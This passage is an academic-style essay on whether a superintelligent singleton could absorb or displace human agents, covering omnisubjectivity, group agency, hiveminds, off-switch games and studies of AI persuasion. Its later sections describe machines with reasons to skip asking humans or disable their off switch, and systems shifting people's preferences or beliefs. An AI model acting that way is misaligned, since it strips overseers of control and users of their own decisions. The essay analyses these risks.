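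Green (2025), in *Omnisubjectivity and Transformative Experience*, starts from experiences that people cannot forecast from anything they have had before, such as the first taste of durian. Part of having such an experience is going from not knowing what it is like to knowing. A God who always knew the taste could never make that change, so he must know what the experience is like without having it. Green thinks imagination can't supply this knowledge but something closer to perception might. A machine, unlike God, can run a model that has never tasted durian and then let it taste some. But then the model makes the discovery, and the machine has only a record of it.

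A moral objection is that if God takes on every feeling, he seems to take on hatred, spite and lust. Mullins (2020), in *Omnisubjectivity and the problem of creepy divine emotions*, develops this into an argument that theologians who deny that God has empathy can use against those who affirm it, and looks for ways to answer it. Zagzebski (2025), in *Replies to Comments on Omnisubjectivity*, insists that knowing what hate is like is not the same as hating. She borrows the philosopher T. J. Mawson's example that remembering yesterday's headache does not set back one's recovery. Likewise, a reader of *Mein Kampf* may come to see the world as Hitler saw it without feeling what he felt, though Mawson warns of some "cognitive seepage".

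If that reply works, it is good news about machines too, because a singleton could know what Ana's grief is like without making anyone grieve. But the reply fits less well with Zagzebski's own earlier remark that the only way to distinguish such feelings is to have them.

It is also unclear that a singleton would need this kind of knowledge. Keller, in *On Omnisubjectivity* (2025), distinguishes three things that God might have: knowledge of every truth, including those that people express with "I"; a grasp of every point of view; and a first-person grasp of what every experience feels like. Having one of these doesn't imply having another. To know what Ana wants and will do, a machine needs to know many truths and have some grasp of points of view, but it may not need a first-person grasp of any experience. Keller also suggested that a first-person grasp of his wife's experience would add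 little if God already understood her perfectly in the way one person understands another. Zagzebski answers that it would let God love her more completely and judge her more justly.

### One experience with two owners

Zagzebski has since moved towards a more radical position. In *Divine Consciousness of Human Consciousness* (2025), she rejects the empathy model because it gives God only a copy of each state, and she assumes that God knows everything directly. William Hasker supports that assumption, arguing that if God knew our minds through some medium, there would be a "shadow area" that God could not see.

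Zagzebski considers a proposal by the philosopher Robert Adams, which resembles Roelofs's view. For Adams, God is a second subject of everyone's experiences. God has my feeling of fear but is not afraid, because God knows what will happen. Zagzebski thinks this fails because the subject is part of the experience. My pain includes its being mine, so two people could not both have it. If God shares only the ache, God has an experience parallel to mine rather than my experience. If God is aware of *me* having the ache, God is observing me as an object, and nobody is aware of themselves in that way.

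She argues that the remaining possibility is that God and the creature are one joint subject of the creature's experience. She compares this with two parents at their child's funeral, whom the philosopher Max Scheler described as sharing a single grief, so that "we grieve" describes one state, not two. On this view, when Cain hates Abel, God is a joint subject of the hatred. She accepts this, and argues that it makes God no more responsible for evil than does the traditional doctrine that nothing happens without God's permission. But she writes that she is "not yet willing to endorse" the conclusion.

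Zagzebski's joint subject would help premise 4 more than anything else in this debate, because it puts a governing mind inside each person's experience. But it assumes that God knows without any medium and is present in everything he has made. Neither is true of a machine, which learns about Ana through cameras, records and conversation and is always in Hasker's shadow area. Zagzebski also holds that every self is necessarily unique and that no two selves can have identical conscious states, so on her view even a flawless model of Ana, if conscious, would be someone else.

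### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

The philosopher David Pearce expects a superintelligence to feel what others feel. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) uses the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" for a mind that has the abilities ordinary intelligence tests measure and is also "able to understand all possible first-person perspectives". He bases this idea on mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which a person who sees someone else get cut may feel a stab of pain as sharp as the victim's. He imagines a mind that responds this way to every sentient being.

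Pearce thinks such a mind could not wantonly hurt anybody. Sociopaths know that their victims suffer and don't care, which he regards as a failure of understanding and not just of character. On this view, Rabinowicz's thief, who is supposed to understand Jones perfectly but is unmoved, does not really understand him. Whoever is right about the thief, a mirror-touch synaesthete who winces at Ana's cut feels a separate pain in their own body, while Ana's pain remains in hers.

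This mind also might not give people what they want. Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want meat-eating humans to carry on as they are, and suggests it might turn a person's matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel". It would understand Ana's wish to keep repairing boats better than she does, but it might still overrule her.

He also denies that a digital computer could be a mind of this kind. He thinks a conscious mind has a unity that separate processors can't produce however they are connected, and he conjectures that brains achieve it through quantum effects. He says this isn't a mainstream view. His superintelligences are our own genetically enhanced descendants, who use ordinary computers as tools. He adds that over a billion Chinese people could never form a single subject, however they were linked. So the writer who comes closest to describing a mind that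 feels for everyone gives two reasons why a digital singleton would not merge people: it would feel nothing, and no network can join separate minds into one.

### Characters in language models

Current AI systems already produce something like a person inside a larger system. A language model can speak as Ana, then as her neighbour, then as a helpful assistant. Murray Shanahan and colleagues described such systems in 2023 as playing roles, which leaves open whether anyone exists apart from the role.

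A character's statements about itself are weak evidence of whether it is a person. Yudkowsky's imagined model claims to be conscious because it has a working copy of whatever makes him claim to be. A language model is trained on text written by billions of conscious people, and would learn to produce the same claim whether or not it had anything like that copy. Language-model twins of real people have so far had modest accuracy, and they would output "I am Ana" just as readily if they were only good imitations.

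Jonathan Birch, in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), argues that the feeling of talking to one lasting companion is an illusion, because different machines may handle successive steps of a conversation. He still allows that there might be consciousness, either in brief flickers as the system produces each piece of text or in a persisting subject that is quite unlike any of the characters it plays. He treats both as speculative possibilities that we do not yet know how to test.

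Birch's hidden actor would be one mind that speaks for everybody, but this does not support the absorption argument. An actor who plays both Hamlet and Ophelia does not merge two people. Similarly, if the hidden actor is the only subject, the Ana it plays is a role, not a person, so it has not absorbed anyone by playing her.

Researchers at Anthropic proposed a different picture in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). Early training teaches a language model to simulate many different characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They leave open how far the underlying network has aims apart from the character's. The possibilities range from a network that has its own aims and uses the assistant as a mask to one that is more like a neutral engine, which runs the character and has no aims. If the network is like an engine, the character is a better candidate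 for a subject than the network is, if there is a subject at all. This is the reverse of Birch's actor analogy.

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), asks what a user is addressing. He favours something like a thread, the series of linked states that belongs to a single conversation. The hardware is an unlikely answer, since one machine serves many conversations at once and one conversation can move between machines. The model as a whole is no better, because it is having millions of conversations with no information passing between them. On this view, a singleton that questioned a language-model Ana in a hundred separate conversations would be dealing with a hundred candidate subjects. They would share a network and a set of memories, but none would know what the others had said.

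## What would make the system and the people one agent

Ana and the singleton could perhaps be one agent even if they were separate subjects of experience. An agent forms views, makes decisions and acts on them, and it may not need a single consciousness for this. A court can reach a verdict even though only its judges are conscious. If thoughts belong to one agent because of how they fit together, they could occur in several people, or in people and a machine. Premise 4 might then be true even if nobody's experiences had merged with anybody else's.

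### Rational unity

The philosopher Carol Rovane (2006), in *Why do individuals matter?*, criticises Kant and other Enlightenment thinkers for assuming that only individual human beings can be persons. She argues that several human beings may together make up one "group person", and that one human being may contain several persons, like Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde. Her earlier book, *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), explains this by basing personhood on a commitment to rational unity rather than on a body or a stream of consciousness.

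A set of attitudes has rational unity to the extent that the attitudes are revised in light of one another. If two beliefs contradict each other, one must be given up. Competing aims are ranked, and the whole set leads to one view of what it would be best to do, all things considered. Nobody achieves this completely, but anyone committed to it treats a contradiction as a fault to correct.

The phrase "all things considered" leaves open which things to consider. Ana considers what she believes and wants, and her neighbour's wishes count only if she cares about them. Rovane thinks nature does not fix this boundary between one agent's considerations and another's. A small child acts on the impulse of the moment, and becomes a lasting agent by taking up projects, such as saving pocket money, that require weighing today's impulse against last month's plan. Some projects require several people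 to weigh things together, and their considerations can then belong to one agent.

Her own department at Columbia University once had to set requirements for its doctoral students. Some of the philosophers wanted two foreign languages, some wanted serious logic, and she wanted only a dissertation. Instead of voting, the members pooled all their considerations and tried to work out together what followed. A vote could have produced a list of requirements, but a student who asked for the reasons would have learned only how the votes fell. In the discussion, she helped to develop lines of thought that she would have set aside if she had been deciding alone. She concludes that these thoughts belonged to the department, although they occurred in her brain, and that the rest of her thoughts made up an agent somewhat smaller than a human being.

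If she is right, people can partly stop being separate agents without any technology. But the commitment to unity has to cover the attitudes in people's own heads, and a singleton does not create such a commitment just by modelling people. Ana believes the footbridge is safe, and the system believes it is not. A single agent with both beliefs would be contradicting itself, but neither Ana nor the system is being inconsistent, and Ana is not at fault for ignoring inspection data she has never seen. When the system warns her, one agent is informing another. Similarly, only the system has to reconcile its records of Ana's wish for a flood wall and her neighbour's wish for none; Ana does not have to reconcile the wishes themselves.

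Ana, her neighbour and the machine could become one agent in this sense if they met every week to plan the river, pooled everything they knew and cared about, and treated the conclusion as their own. That would take effort from all of them, and the machine could not do Ana's part by studying her. The new agent would be concerned only with the river, so Ana's thoughts about her daughter would stay outside it unless the project grew to include everything in her life.

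Coherent extrapolated volition comes closer to a merger, because the machine works out what people would want if they had grown up longer together. If it did this by running simulated people who pooled all their thoughts, the simulated people might become one agent by Rovane's test, but the real Ana would not have taken part in the pooling.

### Views that no member holds

The department had a good reason not to settle everything by voting. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes three judges deciding whether a defendant must pay for an injury. He is liable only if his negligence caused the harm and he had a duty of care towards the victim.

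| | Did his negligence cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge answers consistently, but the majority answers contradict one another. If the court counts votes on the last question, the defendant does not have to pay. If it counts votes on the first two and applies the law to the results, he has to pay, although two of the three judges think he should not.

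A group can even adopt a view that all its members reject. Pettit imagines three workers who own a company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do this only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they could bear the loss of pay. Each worker thinks a different one of these conditions is not met, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three think each condition is met. If the company follows the majority on each condition, it gives up the pay rise though every worker opposes doing so.

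Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that when questions are logically connected in this way, no voting procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of individual views, count everyone equally, decide every question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. Requiring larger majorities prevents contradictions but leaves questions unanswered. With k connected questions, a majority has to be larger than (k − 1)/k to guarantee consistency, which means more than two thirds for three questions and more than 99% for a hundred.

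A group with a purpose can't leave the contradictions unresolved. Suppose a political party resolves in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September to spend more on everything else. It will look ridiculous even if each member has a consistent budget in mind. So such groups usually let earlier decisions settle later ones, whatever the members would now vote for. Pettit argues that a group that does this has beliefs and intentions of its own. Because outsiders can hold it to them, he also counts it as a person, though one "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". It has no senses or feelings, and has views only on the matters it exists to deal with.

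But the company's workers are still agents. The company can act only through them, and an exact copy of the workers and their procedures would also be a copy of the company. Pettit counts the company as a separate agent because its judgements can differ from theirs. All three workers can still think the company made the wrong decision about their pay, and this disagreement needs at least two agents.

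A singleton that tried to follow people's judgements question by question would run into the same contradictions on a much larger scale. To act coherently, it would have to form views that many people, or everyone, rejected. This would make it more clearly an agent in its own right, but would not make the people part of it. Pettit contrasts a political party with the population in an opinion poll. The poll may show majorities for lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else, but nobody can fairly accuse the population of breaking its word, because it never promised to be consistent. People whose preferences a singleton reads are in much the same position.

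Pettit also explains why knowing everything someone believes does not make you that person. Suppose he knows that somebody called PP believes it is raining and that rain makes the roads slippery. This gives him no reason to conclude that the roads are slippery unless he also thinks "I am PP". The system at the footbridge was in the same position with Ana's beliefs.

Some philosophers doubt that groups are ever agents, because members can vote tactically. Judge A, who thinks the defendant should not pay, could also vote "no" on whether the defendant's negligence caused the harm, even if he believes it did. The court would then decide by two votes to one that it did not, and the defendant would not have to pay. If people often vote like this, their own preferences explain the group's verdicts, and there is no need to suppose that the group has a mind. A machine that modelled Judge A well would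 be harder to mislead, since it could rely on his beliefs instead of his votes. But if the critics are right, the case for treating many people as one agent is even weaker.

Pettit and Rovane agree that group agents are possible but disagree about what happens to their members. Pettit gives priority to the human being, who decides whether to act for the group and can usually leave it. Other people also treat the human being as the one in charge, as when they congratulate Jones, an employee, for doing her share of the group's work. Pettit also finds it hard to imagine Jones and her company competing inside one head. Two people with conflicting personal interests may toss a coin when they run out of arguments, but Jones can hardly do that with the part of her that works for the company.

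Rovane replies that this takes the boundaries of the human being as given, although they are as negotiable as any others. She adds that if people leave a group because it behaves badly, the group may go on behaving badly without them. On Pettit's view, Ana would remain a complete agent even if she joined the weekly meetings about the river, but on Rovane's she might not. Neither view implies that a machine's having an accurate record of Ana would be enough to make her part of a group agent.

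### Petersen's teleological threads

Petersen's paperclip machine comes to see other people's goals as continuous with its own, without any act of joining. His argument starts from coherence over time. The philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense cares about pain on every future day except Tuesdays. To save a little money on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Street is tempted to say that two agents are at war in one body. Petersen concludes that an agent has to be able to count on its future self to cooperate with its plans.

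When software copies itself, it can be unclear which copy made an earlier decision. Suppose a machine decides on Monday to bend some wire on Friday, and copies itself on Wednesday. On Friday, two machines remember making the decision. There may be no fact about which of them made it, and it doesn't matter for bending the wire. In Bostrom's "functional soup", the processes that pursue a particular goal form a "teleological thread", and the two copies belong to the same thread.

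Petersen then extends the argument back to the machine's designers. The machine directs its later versions towards its goals, just as its designers directed it towards theirs. It should therefore see the designers as its predecessors and try to work out why they wanted paperclips, which would lead it to make useful ones. A designer might be a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her first boss at an office supply store. But she has predecessors too, and considering their goals in turn leads the machine to the goals of human beings in general.

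Petersen considers the objection that people are compensated for sacrifices they make for their own future selves, but not for those they make for somebody else. For this reason, the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the distinction between individuals "real and fundamental". Petersen replies that software could be as morally valuable as we are and that anyone could duplicate it, so "there is in general no sharp distinction between morally valuable persons". He admits that this is harder to show for human beings, who have separate bodies, than for software copies.

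Duplication would show that some persons have blurred boundaries, but not that Ana and her neighbour do. Noon is easy to tell from midnight, even though there is no sharp line between day and night. Neither Ana nor her neighbour has ever split in two, and neither remembers making the other's plans, so they would not be connected on Parfit's reductionist view.

The thread also seems to mean something different when it is traced back to a predecessor. Two copies share a thread because they pursue the same goal, but a designer is a predecessor because she shaped the machine's goal. If Ana's mother brought her up to repair boats, the mother's hopes may help explain what Ana is trying to do, but they do not make the two women one agent. Likewise, the designers' intentions could be very good evidence of how the machine should understand its task, even if the machine and its designers were entirely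 distinct.

Suppose the machine nevertheless treated everyone's goals as equal to its own and tried to reconcile them all. By Rovane's test, it would have a great deal of rational unity. But Ana would still want the wall, her neighbour would still oppose it, and neither would have committed to resolving the conflict. The machine would therefore be an additional agent, and the people would remain separate agents.

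Petersen estimates a chance of about 30% that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, which is different from the chance that they will absorb anyone. The figure is low because his argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. For example, five independent claims that are each 80% likely have only about a 33% chance of all being true. He also allows for an exception if engineers can specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and size, because the machine would then not need to learn its goal from anyone. He doesn't think coherence is enough to make an agent ethical, since the philosopher Allan Gibbard has described a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

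### Joining minds directly

If two brains could exchange signals as freely as the two halves of one brain do, the case for a single agent would be much stronger. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes this as the reverse of a split-brain operation. The brain's two hemispheres communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut these fibres, each hemisphere has its own knowledge, preferences and attention, which Sotala and Valpola take to mean there are two conscious minds. They expect that linking two people's brains with enough connections, probably at least millions, would create one conscious process that could use the knowledge of both.

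Sotala and Valpola use a theory of attention called biased competition to explain how two linked brains might settle on a single focus of attention. According to the theory, each area of the cortex has to settle on one interpretation of its input. A visual area, for instance, may have to settle whether a shape in the fog is a boat or a rock. If another area is processing the sound of an engine, its signals favour the boat. Once that interpretation wins, it influences other areas, until most of them represent the same object. Sotala and Valpola suggest connecting people through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain, so that they could share memories while keeping several trains of thought going.

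The technology available to them fell far short of this. One experiment they cite used 96 electrodes to let a person control a robotic hand, which is less than one electrode for every two million fibres between the brain's hemispheres. They think scaling up would close the gap, though they acknowledge that many empirical questions remain.

People might want to link their minds for practical reasons. An economist who had merged with a physicist could notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. People with linked minds who were working towards a common goal could also be sure that nobody was leaving the work to the others. In a much weaker form of coalescence, one mind receives another's memories but keeps its own way of thinking. This is the closest form to a singleton's modelling of Ana, and it leaves the person who supplied the memories as separate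 as before.

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by Danaher and Petersen, uses two kinds of unity to measure how far minds have merged. Minds have rational unity when they share beliefs, intentions and reasoning, and phenomenological unity when they share experiences. Both come in degrees. A couple who have planned their lives together for decades may have a good deal of rational unity and very little phenomenological unity. Conjoined twins can share parts of a body and coordinate closely but still have very different personalities.

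In Danaher and Petersen's broad sense, a hivemind exists whenever individuals form a further agent that matters morally, and most people already belong to several minor ones. In the narrow sense, the individuals have dissolved, and nobody could recover them as separate beings. Premise 4 uses the narrow sense. Danaher and Petersen doubt there is a sharp line between the two, and they think even a narrow hivemind might be worth joining for intimacy, impartiality and meaning. In the collective they imagine, each person chooses whether to merge.

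The philosopher Paul Churchland wrote that people with linked brains would understand one another the way one hemisphere of a brain understands the other, "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally". A singleton's knowledge of Ana is propositional, as in the record "Ana wants the yard to stay open". The singleton can affect her by closing a bridge or sending a message, but she can think about the message and ignore it. If her brain were linked to her neighbour's, his worry about his fields could change what she noticed and wanted before she could think about it, and her hopes for the yard could do the same to him.

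A singleton could be built to connect with everyone through implants that let its processing shape their attention and let their thoughts shape its decisions just as directly. The system and the people might then begin to merge. The connection would cause the merger, not the accuracy of the system's models of them. If the influence ran only from the system to the people, the result would be closer to control than to a merger.

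### One being or a coalition

A forum post, *Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence* (2025), proposes five conditions for distinguishing a single being from a coalition. Every level of thought must be able to influence what the whole does, and the whole must influence it in return. The whole must also have a single standpoint on what to do, a criterion for remaining the same being through change, a clear boundary, and one goal of self-maintenance that every part serves. These conditions are meant to describe a typical human being. An employee and a corporation together do not meet them, because the employee has good reason to go home when the corporation would prefer longer hours.

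The post suggests that one person and a personal superintelligence might meet all five conditions, given a two-way link to the brain and a system trained on the person's past choices. Meeting them would be much harder for a singleton. Even if it had such a link to everyone, Ana and her neighbour would still disagree about the wall, so there would be no single standpoint unless the links also changed what they wanted.

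The machine might not have a single standpoint of its own either. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, suggests that a superintelligence could have "superposed" preferences, meaning that it has several rankings of the options and the context determines which one it acts on. Suppose that the singleton pays extra for the high wall when working on flood defence, and pays extra to avoid it when working on farmland. Because it pays both times, it isn't indifferent between the walls, but no single ranking of them explains both choices. Anyone who wanted to know what it preferred would need a rule for deciding which context counts.

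Perrier offers this as a hypothesis. It has some support, because advanced systems are likely to have many components that each evaluate options, which makes the whole resemble a society of smaller agents. But inconsistent choices don't prove that there is no single preference underneath. Perrier also notes that when systems can copy themselves, merge and split, the number of agents can change from one moment to the next. Such a machine could still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if some procedure always settled which ranking prevailed, but it would be organised more like a government with several departments than like one mind.

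## How people could lose their independence, and designs meant to prevent it

A singleton could leave Ana with her own mind and wishes and still take away her say over her life. This would be absorption in the sense of displacement. The system might act on its predictions before people had made up their minds, or change what they wanted. It might also hold so much power that people kept their independence only as long as it let them.

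### Acting before the person decides

Every September, Ana chooses which boats to take on for the winter. Suppose the system predicts her choices so well that it signs the contracts in August. She gets the boats she would have chosen, and she would have got different ones if her preferences were different. Her preferences therefore still affect what happens, but her deliberation in September doesn't, because the contracts are already signed.

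The obvious remedy is for the machine to ask first. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, of a kind now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ, that only the human knows. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and revises them as it watches what the human does. It serves the human's wishes without adopting them. In the paper's example, a robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning should bring some, but should not want coffee itself.

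In such a game, people can also use their choices to show the robot what they prefer. In one example, a person makes two items, either paperclips or staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. But a robot that saw this might conclude that she much preferred paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that understands the game can infer that she has only a slight preference, if any. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

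The same researchers studied the decision to wait for a human's approval in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human switch it off. Let U be what the action is worth to the human, with 0 for switching off. If the human always judges correctly, waiting beats the machine's best alternative by

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

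The first term is the expected benefit the machine would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the expected harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse, and it is better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the system is considering a refit contract for Ana. The contract is worth 10 to her if she wants the job and −20 if she doesn't.

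| System's confidence that she wants the job | Act at once | Ask, if Ana is always right | Ask, if Ana is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

Suppose a system could do a job for Ana that is worth 10 if it is good for her and −20 if it is bad. If the system is 80% sure the job is good, acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking her first has an expected value of 8 if she is always right, because she turns the job down whenever it would be bad for her. At 99%, asking adds only 0.2, and the inconvenience of interrupting her might outweigh that. A system that is certain gains nothing by asking, and if Ana sometimes makes mistakes, asking would lower the expected value.

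Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. A superintelligence that was certain of Ana's wishes and had seen her make mistakes might treat her like the toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

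Knowing things the human doesn't can also give a machine a reason not to ask. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine a person who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

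| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say no on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This gives an overall average of +1. Even with a perfectly rational person, the assistant does better to run the older code without asking, since it can do little harm, and to ask only about the newer code. This raises the average to +7/4.

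Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to ask. A singleton with a complete model of Ana would know nearly that much, so the detailed modelling in premise 1 weakens its reason to consult her. Telling Ana more would not reliably help, because in some of these games the best assistant asks less often when the human is better informed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the related danger that a machine able to get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

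All of this can happen even if the machine's confidence is unjustified, because an overconfident system with a poor model of Ana has the same reason to skip the question as one with an accurate model.

Asking also achieves little if the person can't understand the options. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates this with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up on talking to the ants and decides that some would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want here, since an ant that understood the question would have to be a different sort of creature. In another memoir, the humans are allowed to take only actions that ants could recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they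 can't make an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

One response is to make the machine willing to stop whether or not it has doubts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of separate built-in utilities for this and shows that they guarantee it in a version of the off-switch game. But an off switch only lets somebody stop the machine. Ana could still find signed contracts on her desk every August, and somebody would have to decide who was allowed to switch off a machine that served billions of people.

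People often want to make their own choices, which may give a preference-fulfilling machine a better reason to ask them. Suppose Ana values choosing her own jobs at 1 each time. Even a system that was certain she wanted the refit would score 10 by acting at once and 10.5 by asking her, because the 1 she gains from choosing outweighs the 0.5 lost on average to her occasional mistakes. So a system that models Ana accurately could have reason to leave decisions to her, but only for as long as she cares about making them.

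### Changing what people want

Suppose a few months of gentle persuasion would annoy Ana, lowering the total score by 15, but would leave her enjoying having her work chosen for her, which would count for 2 per job. Each job would then score 12 instead of 10.5, and the system would make up the loss after ten jobs.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in general terms. The usual model of a machine's decisions has one fixed reward function. The paper's model has a different reward function for each cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates events, including moods and beliefs. In an assistance game θ stays the same while the robot learns about it, but in the paper's model the machine's actions can change θ.

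In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer. If he did become one, he would always want to see them. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob still hates it, and each later one scores +100. A machine that adds up his satisfaction at each moment therefore converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. No policy is best by both Bob's current preferences and the ones he would have as a believer.

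The scores alone do not show that the machine did anything wrong. They could be identical if Bob had hated his first piano lesson and loved the later ones, and most people would then be glad that someone had persisted.

Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a machine that maximizes total momentary satisfaction will always change a person if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original could. This is a worry with a singleton, which might plan over someone's whole life. But shorter plans are not safe either. A website designed to maximize only the next click will offer clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead can take into account that readers will stop trusting it.

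### Evidence from present systems

AI systems can already change people's opinions more effectively than skilled human persuaders can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a human or an AI persuader. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them another 4.6 points. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply, since debaters who had practised against it were equally persuasive when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

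So far, AI persuasion has depended little on knowing the person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in which giving the AI personal information added only 0.43 points to its effect. That information was little more than a person's initial view, their reasons for it and nine background facts, so a detailed model of the person might add more. A month after a conversation, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

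Those systems had instructions to persuade. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead had 4,088 Americans simply discuss policy proposals with one of six models. About 44% of them said the discussion had changed their views. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts tended to resemble those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens study balanced material, question experts and debate with one another. This is some evidence that the influence was of a kind people could endorse, though a different process could have produced similar results.

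An AI writing assistant can influence people's views without discussing them. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about contested questions while a biased assistant suggested how to continue. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In two experiments with 2,582 people, the writers' own attitudes moved towards the assistant's bias. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift, Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this could happen because people who write with such an assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and developing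 the ones it offers.

Warnings may work better when they make people distrust the source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. It persuaded them less if they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. People would probably not distrust a singleton in that way if it had served them well for years.

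It is less clear whether AI makes people's views more alike. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked people to write a paragraph giving their opinion and then to edit an AI's version until it reflected their view. In the main study, people made changes only 23% of the time and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. On 22 of 29 measures, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs and their writers as more alike than the unassisted ones. But these ratings measure how the writers came across, and their actual opinions may have stayed as varied as before. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, the spread of opinion rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 after the conversations, which was not clearly more than in the control group. Deliberative polls on the same proposals had narrowed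 the spread.

The writing study suggests a further problem for a machine that learns what people want from what they write. AI assistance made writers seem more extreme and more confident, and warning them about this did not change how often they edited the text or preferred it. If Ana's neighbour used the singleton to draft his letter about the flood wall, the singleton could later read the letter and overestimate how extreme his opinion was or how sure he was of it.

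Some people also hand decisions over to AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, users asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the answer word for word, dozens of times in a conversation. Some users later regretted sending such messages, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

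Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind. Clear signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret following advice may not come back to report it. Taking advice does not by itself make anyone less independent, and Sharma and colleagues point out that losing the ability to navigate by the stars does not disempower someone who has GPS.

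Users gave more approval than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. This resembles Bob's case, since a system that learned from immediate approval would be rewarded for taking over more of people's decisions, even if some people later regretted it.

### Whose preferences should count

To rule out this kind of influence, a designer has to say which version of a person the machine should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a flaw in each.

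| Rule | Preferences that count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the machine for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Can lock them in after the person would have outgrown them |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each moment without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further |
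| Constrained real-time | Those of the moment, provided the machine doesn't alter how they develop | Often leaves the machine with almost nothing it may do |
| Myopic | Those of the moment, with no planning beyond the next step | Still allows clickbait, and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designers regard as correct | Requires the designers to decide which set is correct |
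| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

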